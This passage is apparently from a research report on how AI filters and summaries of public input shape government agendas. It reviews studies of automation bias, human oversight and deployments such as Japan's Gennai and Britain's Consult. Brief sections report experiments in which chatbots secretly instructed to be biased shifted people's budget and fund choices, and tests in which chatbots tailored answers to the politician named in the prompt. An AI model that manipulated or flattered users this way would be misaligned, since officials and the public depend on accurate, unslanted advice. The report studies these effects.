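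This study tested drafting and advice, not filtering. The danger for legislators is text that sounds confident but gets details wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the best-rated models, scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right, with errors such as invented article numbers. The scores are out of date because much stronger models than the six tested existed by late 2026, but a stronger model would still have to guess at motives that nobody wrote down.

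The Department for Transport's results, however, suggest that LLMs do not always make the same mistakes. Its tool uses several LLMs and gives a response a theme only if most of them agree, which worked better than relying on a single answer. If three models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4 percent when their errors are independent, and not at all when they are identical. The actual reduction is probably somewhere in between. To estimate it more exactly, researchers would have to count how often the models got the same messages wrong, and neither the Romanian study nor the department's evaluation reports such a count.

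Voting can also remove correct tags. For example, if a letter about sick calves is really about water but only one of three models tags it that way, the majority vote removes the tag.

### Ranking one problem against another

Most of this evidence concerns sorting and summarizing. Much less of it concerns ranking, and nearly all of that is about how often people mention a theme. Makinson and colleagues compared how themes ranked under Consult's tags and under the reviewers' tags. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average, and they call the rankings nearly identical. But in the example they print, the two most common themes traded places, so a minister who remembered only the top theme would have remembered a different one. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. On two other questions, one theme moved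 by five places.

In the disability test, themes moved half a place in the ranking on average, and only 4 out of 140 moved more than two places. The Incubator for AI left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses to a question, because small changes in their counts could cause large jumps in rank. This makes statistical sense, but it means the test can't show what happens to rare themes.

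Canada's report gave no numbers. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news outlet BetaKit, searched the responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. Productivity came up in only 21 percent. The official report lists AI adoption as the second theme because it follows the order of the consultation questions, so BetaKit reads too much into the order when it suggests that the report gave productivity too much prominence. Keyword counts are also crude, since a person who writes that privacy fears are exaggerated still uses the word "privacy". But BetaKit is right that a reader of the report can't tell whether a concern came from 50 people or 5,000. ISED's minister's office did not explain how the department had weighted the responses.

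Even accurate counts depend on decisions about what to count. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review of water regulation, received 50,114 responses, more than 96 percent of which came through four organized campaigns. Its staff combined campaign responses with the others where the questions matched and reported them separately where they didn't. On questions where campaigns supplied most of the responses, that choice could affect the ranking of themes far more than any tagging errors by the software.

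None of these tests asked an LLM to decide which of several problems was more serious. Researchers could test this by giving a model the complaints and inspection reports that officials had before a known failure, and checking how highly it ranked the problem that later proved serious. They would have to make sure the model had not learned about the failure in training. They would also have to include many problems that never became serious, since otherwise a model that rated every problem urgent would seem to have predicted the failure.

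## Experiments on how officials respond to filtered advice

Summaries and rankings change what governments do only if officials follow them. People who work with automated advice can show automation bias, which means following a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. They can also show selective adherence, which means following advice that fits their existing view and discounting advice that doesn't.

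These habits have different effects on the weights that officials give to signals. As an illustration, suppose an official scores problems from 0 to 10 and then moves part of the way toward the filter's score:

new score = old score + d × (filter's score − old score)

Here d is deference, from 0 (ignoring the filter) to 1 (copying it). The official gives farm runoff a 6 and well water a 4, and the filter gives both an 8. If deference is uniform, with d = 0.5 for both problems, the new scores are 7 and 6, so the gap halves from 2 to 1. If d is 1 for both, only the filter's scores count. But if the official already worries about runoff, and so trusts the filter more on that subject (d = 0.8) than on wells (d = 0.2), the scores become 7.6 and 4.8. The gap grows to 2.8, even though the filter rated the problems equally. Selective adherence of this kind strengthens the priorities officials already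 had.

### Experiments from before LLMs

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both habits in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. But participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

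The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made civil servants more alert to bias. They may be right, but ordinary professional caution would produce the same result.

Comparing an algorithm with a human expert is a narrow test of automation bias, because it doesn't detect people who follow both too readily. The weights depend on how far officials follow the filter at all. In a survey experiment on hiring, *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* found that 538 public managers gave AI advice and human advice equal weight. By the Dutch standard that isn't automation bias, but it still means software influences decisions as much as a colleague does. After a reminder that discrimination in hiring is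 illegal, the managers may even have prioritized AI advice, so a small change in instructions might change d.

Working officials can also be selective when no ethnic stereotype is involved. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. This selectivity gives some protection against a faulty system, but it also means officials may be least receptive when a filter finds something they didn't expect. For example, a head of unit who has always treated smelly water as a plumbing complaint might dismiss an alert about the valley.

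### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed LLM experiments, with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Their work is close to government work because they help people apply for benefits, though government staff decide on the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question.

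The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test in advance, with between 53 and 100 percent correct depending on the group, so the results depend less on how good chatbots were at the time. They also asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, which left them only their own knowledge for checking the suggestions.

The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots (96 to 100 percent accurate) averaged 76 percent, and those with the worst (53 to 73 percent accurate) averaged 57 percent. Caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation with how accurate it really was (0.04).

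Gosciak and colleagues also compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions for 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong one.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% right | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% right | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% right | 68% | 13% |

These figures imply that a chatbot must be more accurate to help on easy questions than on hard ones. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts about 45, so the chatbot has to be right about 81 percent of the time to break even. On hard questions, it breaks even at 17 percent. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them. Still, the gap suggests that a filter could help a ministry most with unfamiliar problems and do the most damage with problems its staff would have recognized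 on their own.

Caseworkers also turned down good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. A government that improves its filter may therefore see little benefit if officials can't tell that it has improved. The suggestions also saved almost no time. The median question took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the Central Bank of Ireland that compared people using generative AI with a control group on two kinds of public-sector work. When the task was to find information in complex documents, AI users' answers were 17 percent better and they finished 34 percent faster. On a data analysis task, their answers were 12 percent worse. An official who learned to trust the software with documents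 would be mistaken to trust it equally with data analysis.

### Does human review restore independent judgment?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, which works only if reviewers notice errors. Some measured error rates look reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to check the advice, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

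*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar rate among pathologists who used AI to estimate the share of tumor cells in a sample. They gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent.

These rates make human review look better than it was, because they include cases in which the advice was right. In the aircraft experiment, about half of the AI recommendations were wrong, so the public switched to roughly 18 percent of the wrong ones and the cadets to about 8 percent. In the pathology study, the AI led experts to reverse their judgment only 67 times, and 38 of those reversals were from right to wrong. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

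The cadets' results are also encouraging because d rose with evidence of reliability, as it should. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent accuracy in practice rounds compared with the public's 52 percent, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

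In both studies, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the caseworkers saw the suggestion along with the question, and wrong suggestions harmed their answers much more. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but the Department for Transport's tests also suggest that the order matters, since its reviewers agreed with the software more when they started from its answers. A ministry could apply this with little extra work by having a reviewer read a sample of the original messages and write down the main problems in them before opening the AI summary.

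The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. An official who would have to search 40,000 messages to check a doubtful line in a summary faces a much stronger temptation to let it stand.

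Warning reviewers about a known flaw may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had help from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, some from a "fair" AI that did not, and the rest had no AI. All of them could see the applicants' characteristics. The researchers warned users of the first AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those users followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's.

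A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues puts that rate at 55 percent. This is not high, because someone choosing between two applicants by coin toss would agree with the AI about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that reviewers obeyed a biased AI, and better evidence that they treated it no differently from an unbiased one. Participants also earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, which gave them a reason to disregard the warning. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

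All of these reviewers saw a specific piece of advice that might be wrong. None of the experiments measured how often people notice that a summary has left something out, such as the well driller's letter, but they probably notice omissions less often than visible errors.

### How framing shifts priorities

The experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in weights tested members of the public. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants then discussed their budget with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and made a final allocation. The experiment provided no other source of information.

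Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8.5 percentage points of their budget. They took 5.7 points from education and 2.7 from welfare, and added 5.5 to veterans' services and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about as much in the other direction. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. The chatbot was an old model instructed to take sides, so the experiment shows how much a biased adviser can influence people but doesn't measure how biased ordinary models are. A real mayor would probably also have firmer views about the budget than the participants.

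Disclosing an adviser's interests doesn't necessarily reduce the adviser's influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had online participants choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

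General political opinions seem harder to move. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that result from a field experiment. This may be because people have settled views about politics but not about a fund or a budget they have just seen. If so, framing would matter most for obscure problems, where officials know little beyond what the filter passes on.

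Officials may also introduce the slant themselves through their prompts. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026) describes small tests using prompts like those officials might write. One prompt named the German politician the answer was for and repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Switching between a center-left and a center-right politician still changed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. This did not happen in every test, and AlgorithmWatch tested only chatbots, not the people who read their answers. But it suggests that advice can fit an official's prior view before the official has a chance to read it selectively.

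Knowing about this kind of flattery would only partly solve the problem. In the formal model from *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, sophisticated readers can correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the facts.

None of these experiments changed only the order of the items in an AI answer, so they don't show how much officials neglect the bottom of an AI-ranked list.

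### What officials choose to look at

Almost all of these experiments gave participants a task and measured how well they did it. Agenda setting starts earlier, when somebody decides that a subject is worth any time. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a field experiment on that decision, though it did not include an AI filter. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the organization. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

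Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent relative to the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Presenting AI as an ethical issue worked as well as presenting it as an economic one. Offices responded more to both stories and expert information in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI.

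At this first stage, legislators' offices seem to give stories about as much weight as expertise. An AI summary that kept the laboratory reading from the valley but cut the vet's account of the sick calves might be accurate, but it would remove one of the two things that got legislators' attention. However, a click is a weak sign of interest, and all the emails came from one sender on one subject.

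Little is known about what happens when officials use a filter for months. They might learn where it fails, or they might stop checking it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article written by researchers for The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it repeatedly and getting an explanation of how it worked. There is even less evidence about legislators. Lucau and Voicu, for example, present LLMs as advisers to politicians but tested only the models.

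A new trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, is due to run until 2028 and will study whether an AI platform helps economic policymakers use research. Researchers plan to measure attitudes, self-reported practice and use of the platform, so the trial may not show whether policymakers start to work on different problems.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, offers a more useful design. It tests whether different algorithmic scores for the same applicant lead to different decisions, so it doesn't need to establish whether the algorithm or the human is right. A ministry could similarly take two equally defensible rankings of the same month's messages, assign them at random to comparable units, and record which problems each unit was working on three months later.

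## What governments have deployed and what has been observed

Most AI tools that governments use to process incoming information work on a subject somebody has already chosen. For example, an agency collects public comments after it proposes a rule, and a ministry drafts an answer after a legislator asks a question. These tools can change what officials notice within a subject, but they don't determine whether officials look into contaminated wells or late trains. Fewer tools look for problems nobody has asked about. These matter more for setting agendas, but there is less evidence about them.

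### Comments on American regulations

American federal agencies make many of their rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must respond to the significant comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that a single proposal may attract thousands of significant comments, and that a court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to them.

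Several agencies now use or test AI on these comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Both examples appear in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg story. Staff can presumably still open the original comments, but the senior officials who decide on a rule will probably see mostly categories and totals.

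An agency's legal duty to answer comments has little to do with how many people make each point. Suppose 4,000 people oppose a limit on a solvent because of the cost, and one chemist opposes it because the approved test can't detect the solvent at that level. The software labels all 4,001 as opposed. The agency can answer the 4,000 in one paragraph, but it may lose in court if it never answers the chemist.

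This duty gives American agencies, unlike a ministry reading its ordinary mail, a reason to look for unusual points. The chemist can cite the ignored comment in a lawsuit, but the well driller will probably never learn that a summary left out the letter about the airfield. If AI filters drop unusual points, rulemaking is one of the likelier places for people to discover the mistakes.

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies shouldn't use an LLM where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work by hand. Summaries of public comments may fail this test, because the obvious way to find out what a summary missed is to read all the comments. Ascher suggests two easier checks. An agency could run the software on past rulemakings and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. It could also check whether a summary of new comments covers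 a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant.

The second check can reveal far more than reading comments at random. Suppose 20 of 10,000 comments are significant and the software misses two of them. A random sample of 500 has only about a 10 percent chance of including either missed comment. If staff already know of 10 significant comments and the software has a 10 percent chance of missing each, they have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one mistake. However, staff are most likely to know about comments from large companies and campaign groups, so the software could pass this check and still miss the unknown chemist.

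AI drafting has prompted legal warnings too. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google's Gemini to write proposed rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency skips required procedures (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Former federal officials gave Bloomberg a similar warning. The law requires reasoned decisions, but the AI specialist Hans van Oostrom told Bloomberg that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

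Van Oostrom's point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can inspect how a junior lawyer's brain works either. An official seems to be in a reasonable position if they have checked the draft and can defend each reason in it, but not if they signed it without working through the reasons. These are all predictions about what courts might do, not rulings.

Drafting tools reduce a different kind of work than comment filters do. They make it easier to write a long rule that officials have already agreed on, which in Jones and Baumgartner's terms lowers a transaction cost. An agency that has made up its mind could therefore change many more rules in a year, though it would still have to take comments and might still face lawsuits.

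### Japan's Gennai

Japan is giving one AI platform, called Gennai, to about 180,000 officials across all its ministries. On October 30, 2026, the government added a prototype that drafts answers to questions in parliament, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*. Officials had already used Gennai to draft such answers. In May, the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai," Digital Today reported.

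The new tool follows the usual steps for preparing an answer. The table draws on *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news report on the agency's documents.

| Step | What the software does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Picks out the main points | Receive the legislator's notice |
| Clarifying it | Lists points to confirm | Talk to the legislator |
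| Finding material | Searches and organizes past answers and other sources | Choose what goes into the library |
| Drafting | Writes one or more drafts | Edit them |
| Checking | Suggests follow-up questions and flags contradictions | Check facts and wording against the sources |
| Approval | Nothing | Agree on the text with other ministries and finalize it |

The official who drafts the answer sees the original question and can open every source, while the minister may see only the finished text. The software influences both people by affecting which past answers the drafter reads.

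Ministries relied on precedent long before AI, and consistency in official answers is usually a virtue. But the tool could make precedent harder to depart from. Staff can add finished answers to the library, where the software will find them next time, and the contradiction check makes any change of position conspicuous. As a hypothetical example, if each new answer about well water keeps 80 percent of the previous gap between the ministry's answers and actual conditions, the gap falls below half its original size after four answers. If the tool raises that share to 90 percent, it takes seven answers.

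The check could also have the opposite effect. If staff add a new laboratory report to the library, the software may flag that last year's reassuring answer contradicts it. The Diet publishes its debates, so researchers could find out which effect is stronger by comparing how closely ministers' answers follow earlier answers before and after the agency starts the full service, planned for January 2027.

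The agency's main aim is to save time, but the only test result that 日本時事新聞 reports is that about 80 percent of the evaluators who answered a survey wanted to use the tool. In early 2026, ministries finished their answers for a committee day at 1:27 a.m. on average, 6 hours and 59 minutes after they could start on the last one. That average varied from 6 hours and 30 minutes to 7 hours and 16 minutes across the six sessions surveyed since 2022, before the tool existed, so a drop of half an hour in 2027 could be normal variation. To detect a modest saving, the agency would need to time individual answers, including the work of checking the drafts.

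Faster answers could also make parliamentary questions less effective as signals. A question that keeps officials at work past midnight at least makes them think about it. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling on the same risk in rulemaking: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." But a tired official who copies an old answer may not think much about the question either, and the agency hopes that staff will use the time saved to study its background.

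Japan's legislators may soon use AI too. *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a cross-party group proposed introducing AI in the secretariats of both chambers of the Diet to support research. This could help legislators find problems that ministries have missed, unless they and the ministries relied on similar models.

Gennai also includes a tool for sorting thousands or tens of thousands of public comments. The Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026) describes using it with labels that staff define in advance or labels that the AI generates. If staff define the labels, the software can file the driller's letter only under a topic they expected. AI-generated labels could include the airfield, unless the software merges it into "water quality".

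Since October 20, officials have also been able to build their own AI agents and write "skills" for them. A skill is a set of instructions that records how an office does a task, including its criteria and exceptions. The agency plans to let ministries share skills across the government, which should spread good methods but could also spread mistakes. If a popular skill for sorting complaints sends every message about sick animals to the agriculture desk, every office that copies it will split up letters like the valley's in the same way. Switching to another of the AI models Gennai offers would not fix this, because the mistake would be in the instructions.

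### British consultations and asylum interviews

In Britain, the most publicized savings come from Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses. The government said Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water regulation in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Stokel-Walker reports the government's estimate that using AI in this way could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which would be the work of about 340 people working 220 days each.

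The 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read everything. Since nearly all the responses came from organized campaigns, the experts may have concentrated on the remaining 2,000 or so, but that would still have allowed only about 40 seconds for each. Ministers and other readers of the results depended on what the software and this brief check found.

The water review may also be a poor basis for estimating savings elsewhere. Near-identical campaign letters are quick to sort by hand too, since a clerk can put them in one pile. With 5,000 long and varied letters, AI might save less time per letter, or more if reading them by hand would have been very slow.

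The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses AI to summarize asylum interviews. According to documents from the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization, 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 percent) failed. If these were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 16 and 28 percent. The figure doesn't show how serious the failures were or whether any changed a decision.

The asylum tool summarises interviews in individual cases that the Home Office has to decide anyway, so it does not set an agenda. It is relevant only by analogy, because it also puts a summary between an official and what somebody said. A caseworker who doubts a summary can go back to one transcript, while a minister checking a consultation summary would have to search thousands of responses. People whose letters are left out of a summary also lack an asylum seeker's right to appeal, because there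 is no decision to appeal against. A 22 percent failure rate for interview summaries does not directly measure how reliable consultation summaries are, but it is a good reason to check summaries that affect many people at once.

### Tools that look for problems

The US Treasury has reported a tool that comes closer to setting an agenda. According to Ascher, it can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using an LLM to repeal half of all federal regulations. An official who read only the resulting list would not see the regulations the software had left out.

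In the DOGE plan, people had already chosen deregulation as the priority, and software would help choose which regulations to cut. The goal of cutting half of them could affect the outcome more than the quality of the software. If an agency has 1,000 regulations and only 200 are clearly outdated, software that has to recommend 500 for repeal will include at least 300 that are not clearly outdated, however well it ranks them. Ascher argues that agencies should view such ambitious plans with "extreme skepticism", because staff could not properly review so much AI output.

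Legislatures also use AI to sort and flag proposals. The Italian Senate has described software that groups similar amendments and flags those that opponents may have submitted to cause delay. This helps staff compare thousands of proposals, and they can still read every amendment. But legislators in a hurry may skip the flagged ones, and a serious amendment about a small problem could look like a delaying tactic if its author submitted it along with 500 others.

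In Estonia, an AI alert reached the top of the government. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public used AI to build a tool for finding mistakes in bills. It flagged flaws that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check its bills. The alert was easy to act on because it pointed to specific text that anyone could read and the loss could be measured in euros. A report of odd-smelling water in one valley would have neither advantage. This is only one success, and a fair test would also count the harmless clauses the tool flagged.

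Google Flu Trends, which predates LLMs, estimated flu levels from web searches. In the American flu season of 2012–13, it estimated about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the official data showed, probably in part because heavy news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. AI alerts could start a cascade in the same way, if attention to one alert produces signals that trigger more alerts.

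### Where governments use AI, and the case for more

*Artificial Intelligence in Policymaking* (Lnenicka, Clarinval and colleagues, 2026) examined policy documents from eight European countries and found 33 actions that use AI. Several concerned agenda setting, data infrastructure or digital public services, but far fewer concerned monitoring how policies are carried out, evaluating them or assigning responsibility. These documents show what governments say they are doing or plan to do, not how often officials use each tool.

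If practice follows these plans, governments may get better at noticing new problems than at noticing that an existing policy has failed. That would limit how much AI could smooth policy change. A ministry that used AI to find contaminated wells but didn't check whether the cleanup worked could still let the next error build up for years.

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026), a former British government official, describes one such failure, a £3.7 billion reform of probation that began in 2014. It paid 21 private companies partly by results, but data on reoffending took two years to arrive and could not show which company was responsible. The Ministry of Justice had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert argues that there was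 no early signal that would have let anyone intervene.

This is a strong argument for better monitoring but a weaker one for AI. By Gilbert's own account, probation staff objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. The ministry had some early warning and continued with the reform. Software might have helped if it had detected problems in local records before the official statistics came out, but it could not have made ministers listen to their staff.

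Gilbert's second example suggests a more modest use of AI. In 2022, the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found no polling on whether the public cared, and doubts that anyone involved had read the decades of research on how such labels affect people. An LLM could have summarized that research in minutes. Japan's Digital Agency similarly argues in *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) that generative AI makes gathering evidence for policy more efficient. Using AI this way would lower what Jones and colleagues call information costs, but only after someone had thought to ask for the evidence.

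### Signs of a change in agendas

A survey of Gennai's users provides weak evidence that AI may affect which problems officials work on. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an AI-written summary of the Digital Agency's first user survey, gives results from 6,439 respondents. Gennai saved an estimated 1.83 hours per user per week, although 31.2 percent of respondents rarely or never used it. Some wrote that they had used the time for deeper thinking or for work they had never been able to get to. In an inspectorate, that work might include old complaints about a valley's water. Small problems could then get attention sooner, as the smoothing prediction requires.

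This is weak evidence because officials estimated their own savings, people who liked the software may have been more likely to answer, and the summary doesn't identify the neglected work. Time saved is also not always a good measure of benefit. Some respondents said AI had made their work take longer but let them aim for a higher standard, and the estimate counts that extra time as a loss.

Other official figures mostly measure use. The Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) reports that about 950 of the agency's 1,200 staff used Gennai more than 65,000 times from May to July 2025. Its *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 all Japanese ministries used generative AI, 18 of 25 had made it available throughout the ministry, and none had reported a "risk case". The absence of reports is weak evidence that filtering is safe, because officials can't report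 a missing letter they never learn about. France has also run a trial with 10,000 licenses. Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) sets out to measure how civil servants use and perceive the assistant and what effect it has.

These figures show that many officials use AI and that some believe it saves them time, but not that a ministry took up a problem sooner, later or not at all because of it. The Estonian case comes closest to an observed effect, but the alert there came from outside the government. Even without the alert, falling tax revenue would probably have exposed the mistake eventually.

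The Digital Agency opened its large pilot of Gennai to about 100,000 officials on May 29, 2026, and planned to expand it gradually to about 180,000. If comparable offices got access at different times, researchers could compare how long each took to act on a new kind of complaint. They would need the dates of the first complaint and the first action, and a record of what the software had shown to whom. The comparison would have to use the months when some offices still lacked the software.

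## How people who send signals to government adapt

People who write to government can use AI too, so the messages that reach a filter will come to differ from those officials tested it on. AI makes it easier to write a plausible letter, comment, claim or request, so officials should expect more of them and can infer less from how well written each one is.

### What a letter used to show

Legislators have long treated mail as a sign of how strongly people feel, because writing a letter takes effort, as the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The effort also discouraged people who cared only a little. Suppose 100 people in a valley have contaminated wells, and 10,000 people elsewhere mildly dislike a new bus timetable. If half of the first group and 1 percent of the second write in, officials get 50 letters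 about wells and 100 about buses. If AI makes writing almost effortless and those shares rise to 60 and 20 percent, officials get 60 letters about wells and 2,000 about buses, even though nobody has lied or feels any differently.

Polished writing becomes less informative for the same reason. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that institutions often treat fluency, structure and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once AI help with writing is common, these features reveal little about either. Identity checks don't solve this, because the senders may all be real people who agree with every word they send.

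In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether American state legislators treated AI-written mail differently from human-written mail. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and GPT-3, an early LLM, produced more letters based on theirs. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human-written messages and 15.4 percent of the AI-written ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). At those rates, a campaign would need about 580 human-written letters or 650 AI-written ones to get 100 replies, and the extra 70 would cost almost nothing.

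A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office may send a standard answer to mail it doubts. The experiment did not measure whether the letters changed anyone's priorities. GPT-3 also made mistakes that newer models rarely make, such as a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", a "single father". Some legislators said they could recognize fakes by the lack of local detail, but a current LLM could easily add such detail from a local news story.

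### How much AI-written input arrives

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that LLMs had written or substantially changed 17.7 percent of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by August 2024. The method had a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent on complaints from before ChatGPT. Most of the increase had happened by August 2023, so use may have leveled off, or AI text may have become harder to recognize.

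For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran detection software on 1,600 civil complaints from American federal courts. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. People without lawyers filed 16.8 percent of civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run average of 11 percent. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found nearly the same increase.

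Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement also push people into court without lawyers. The first objection is fairly weak here, because the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. The second is stronger, because many people may have used AI to write complaints they would have filed anyway. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

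Some channels show little change. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* examined 144 comments in two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. Detection software rated 131 as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, which already had the means to write to regulators. There seems to be no comparable recent count for mail to legislators.

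### Flooding

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if they have tools such as web search. Flooding can be quantitative (more requests) or qualitative (longer or more complicated ones). In German social courts, for example, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

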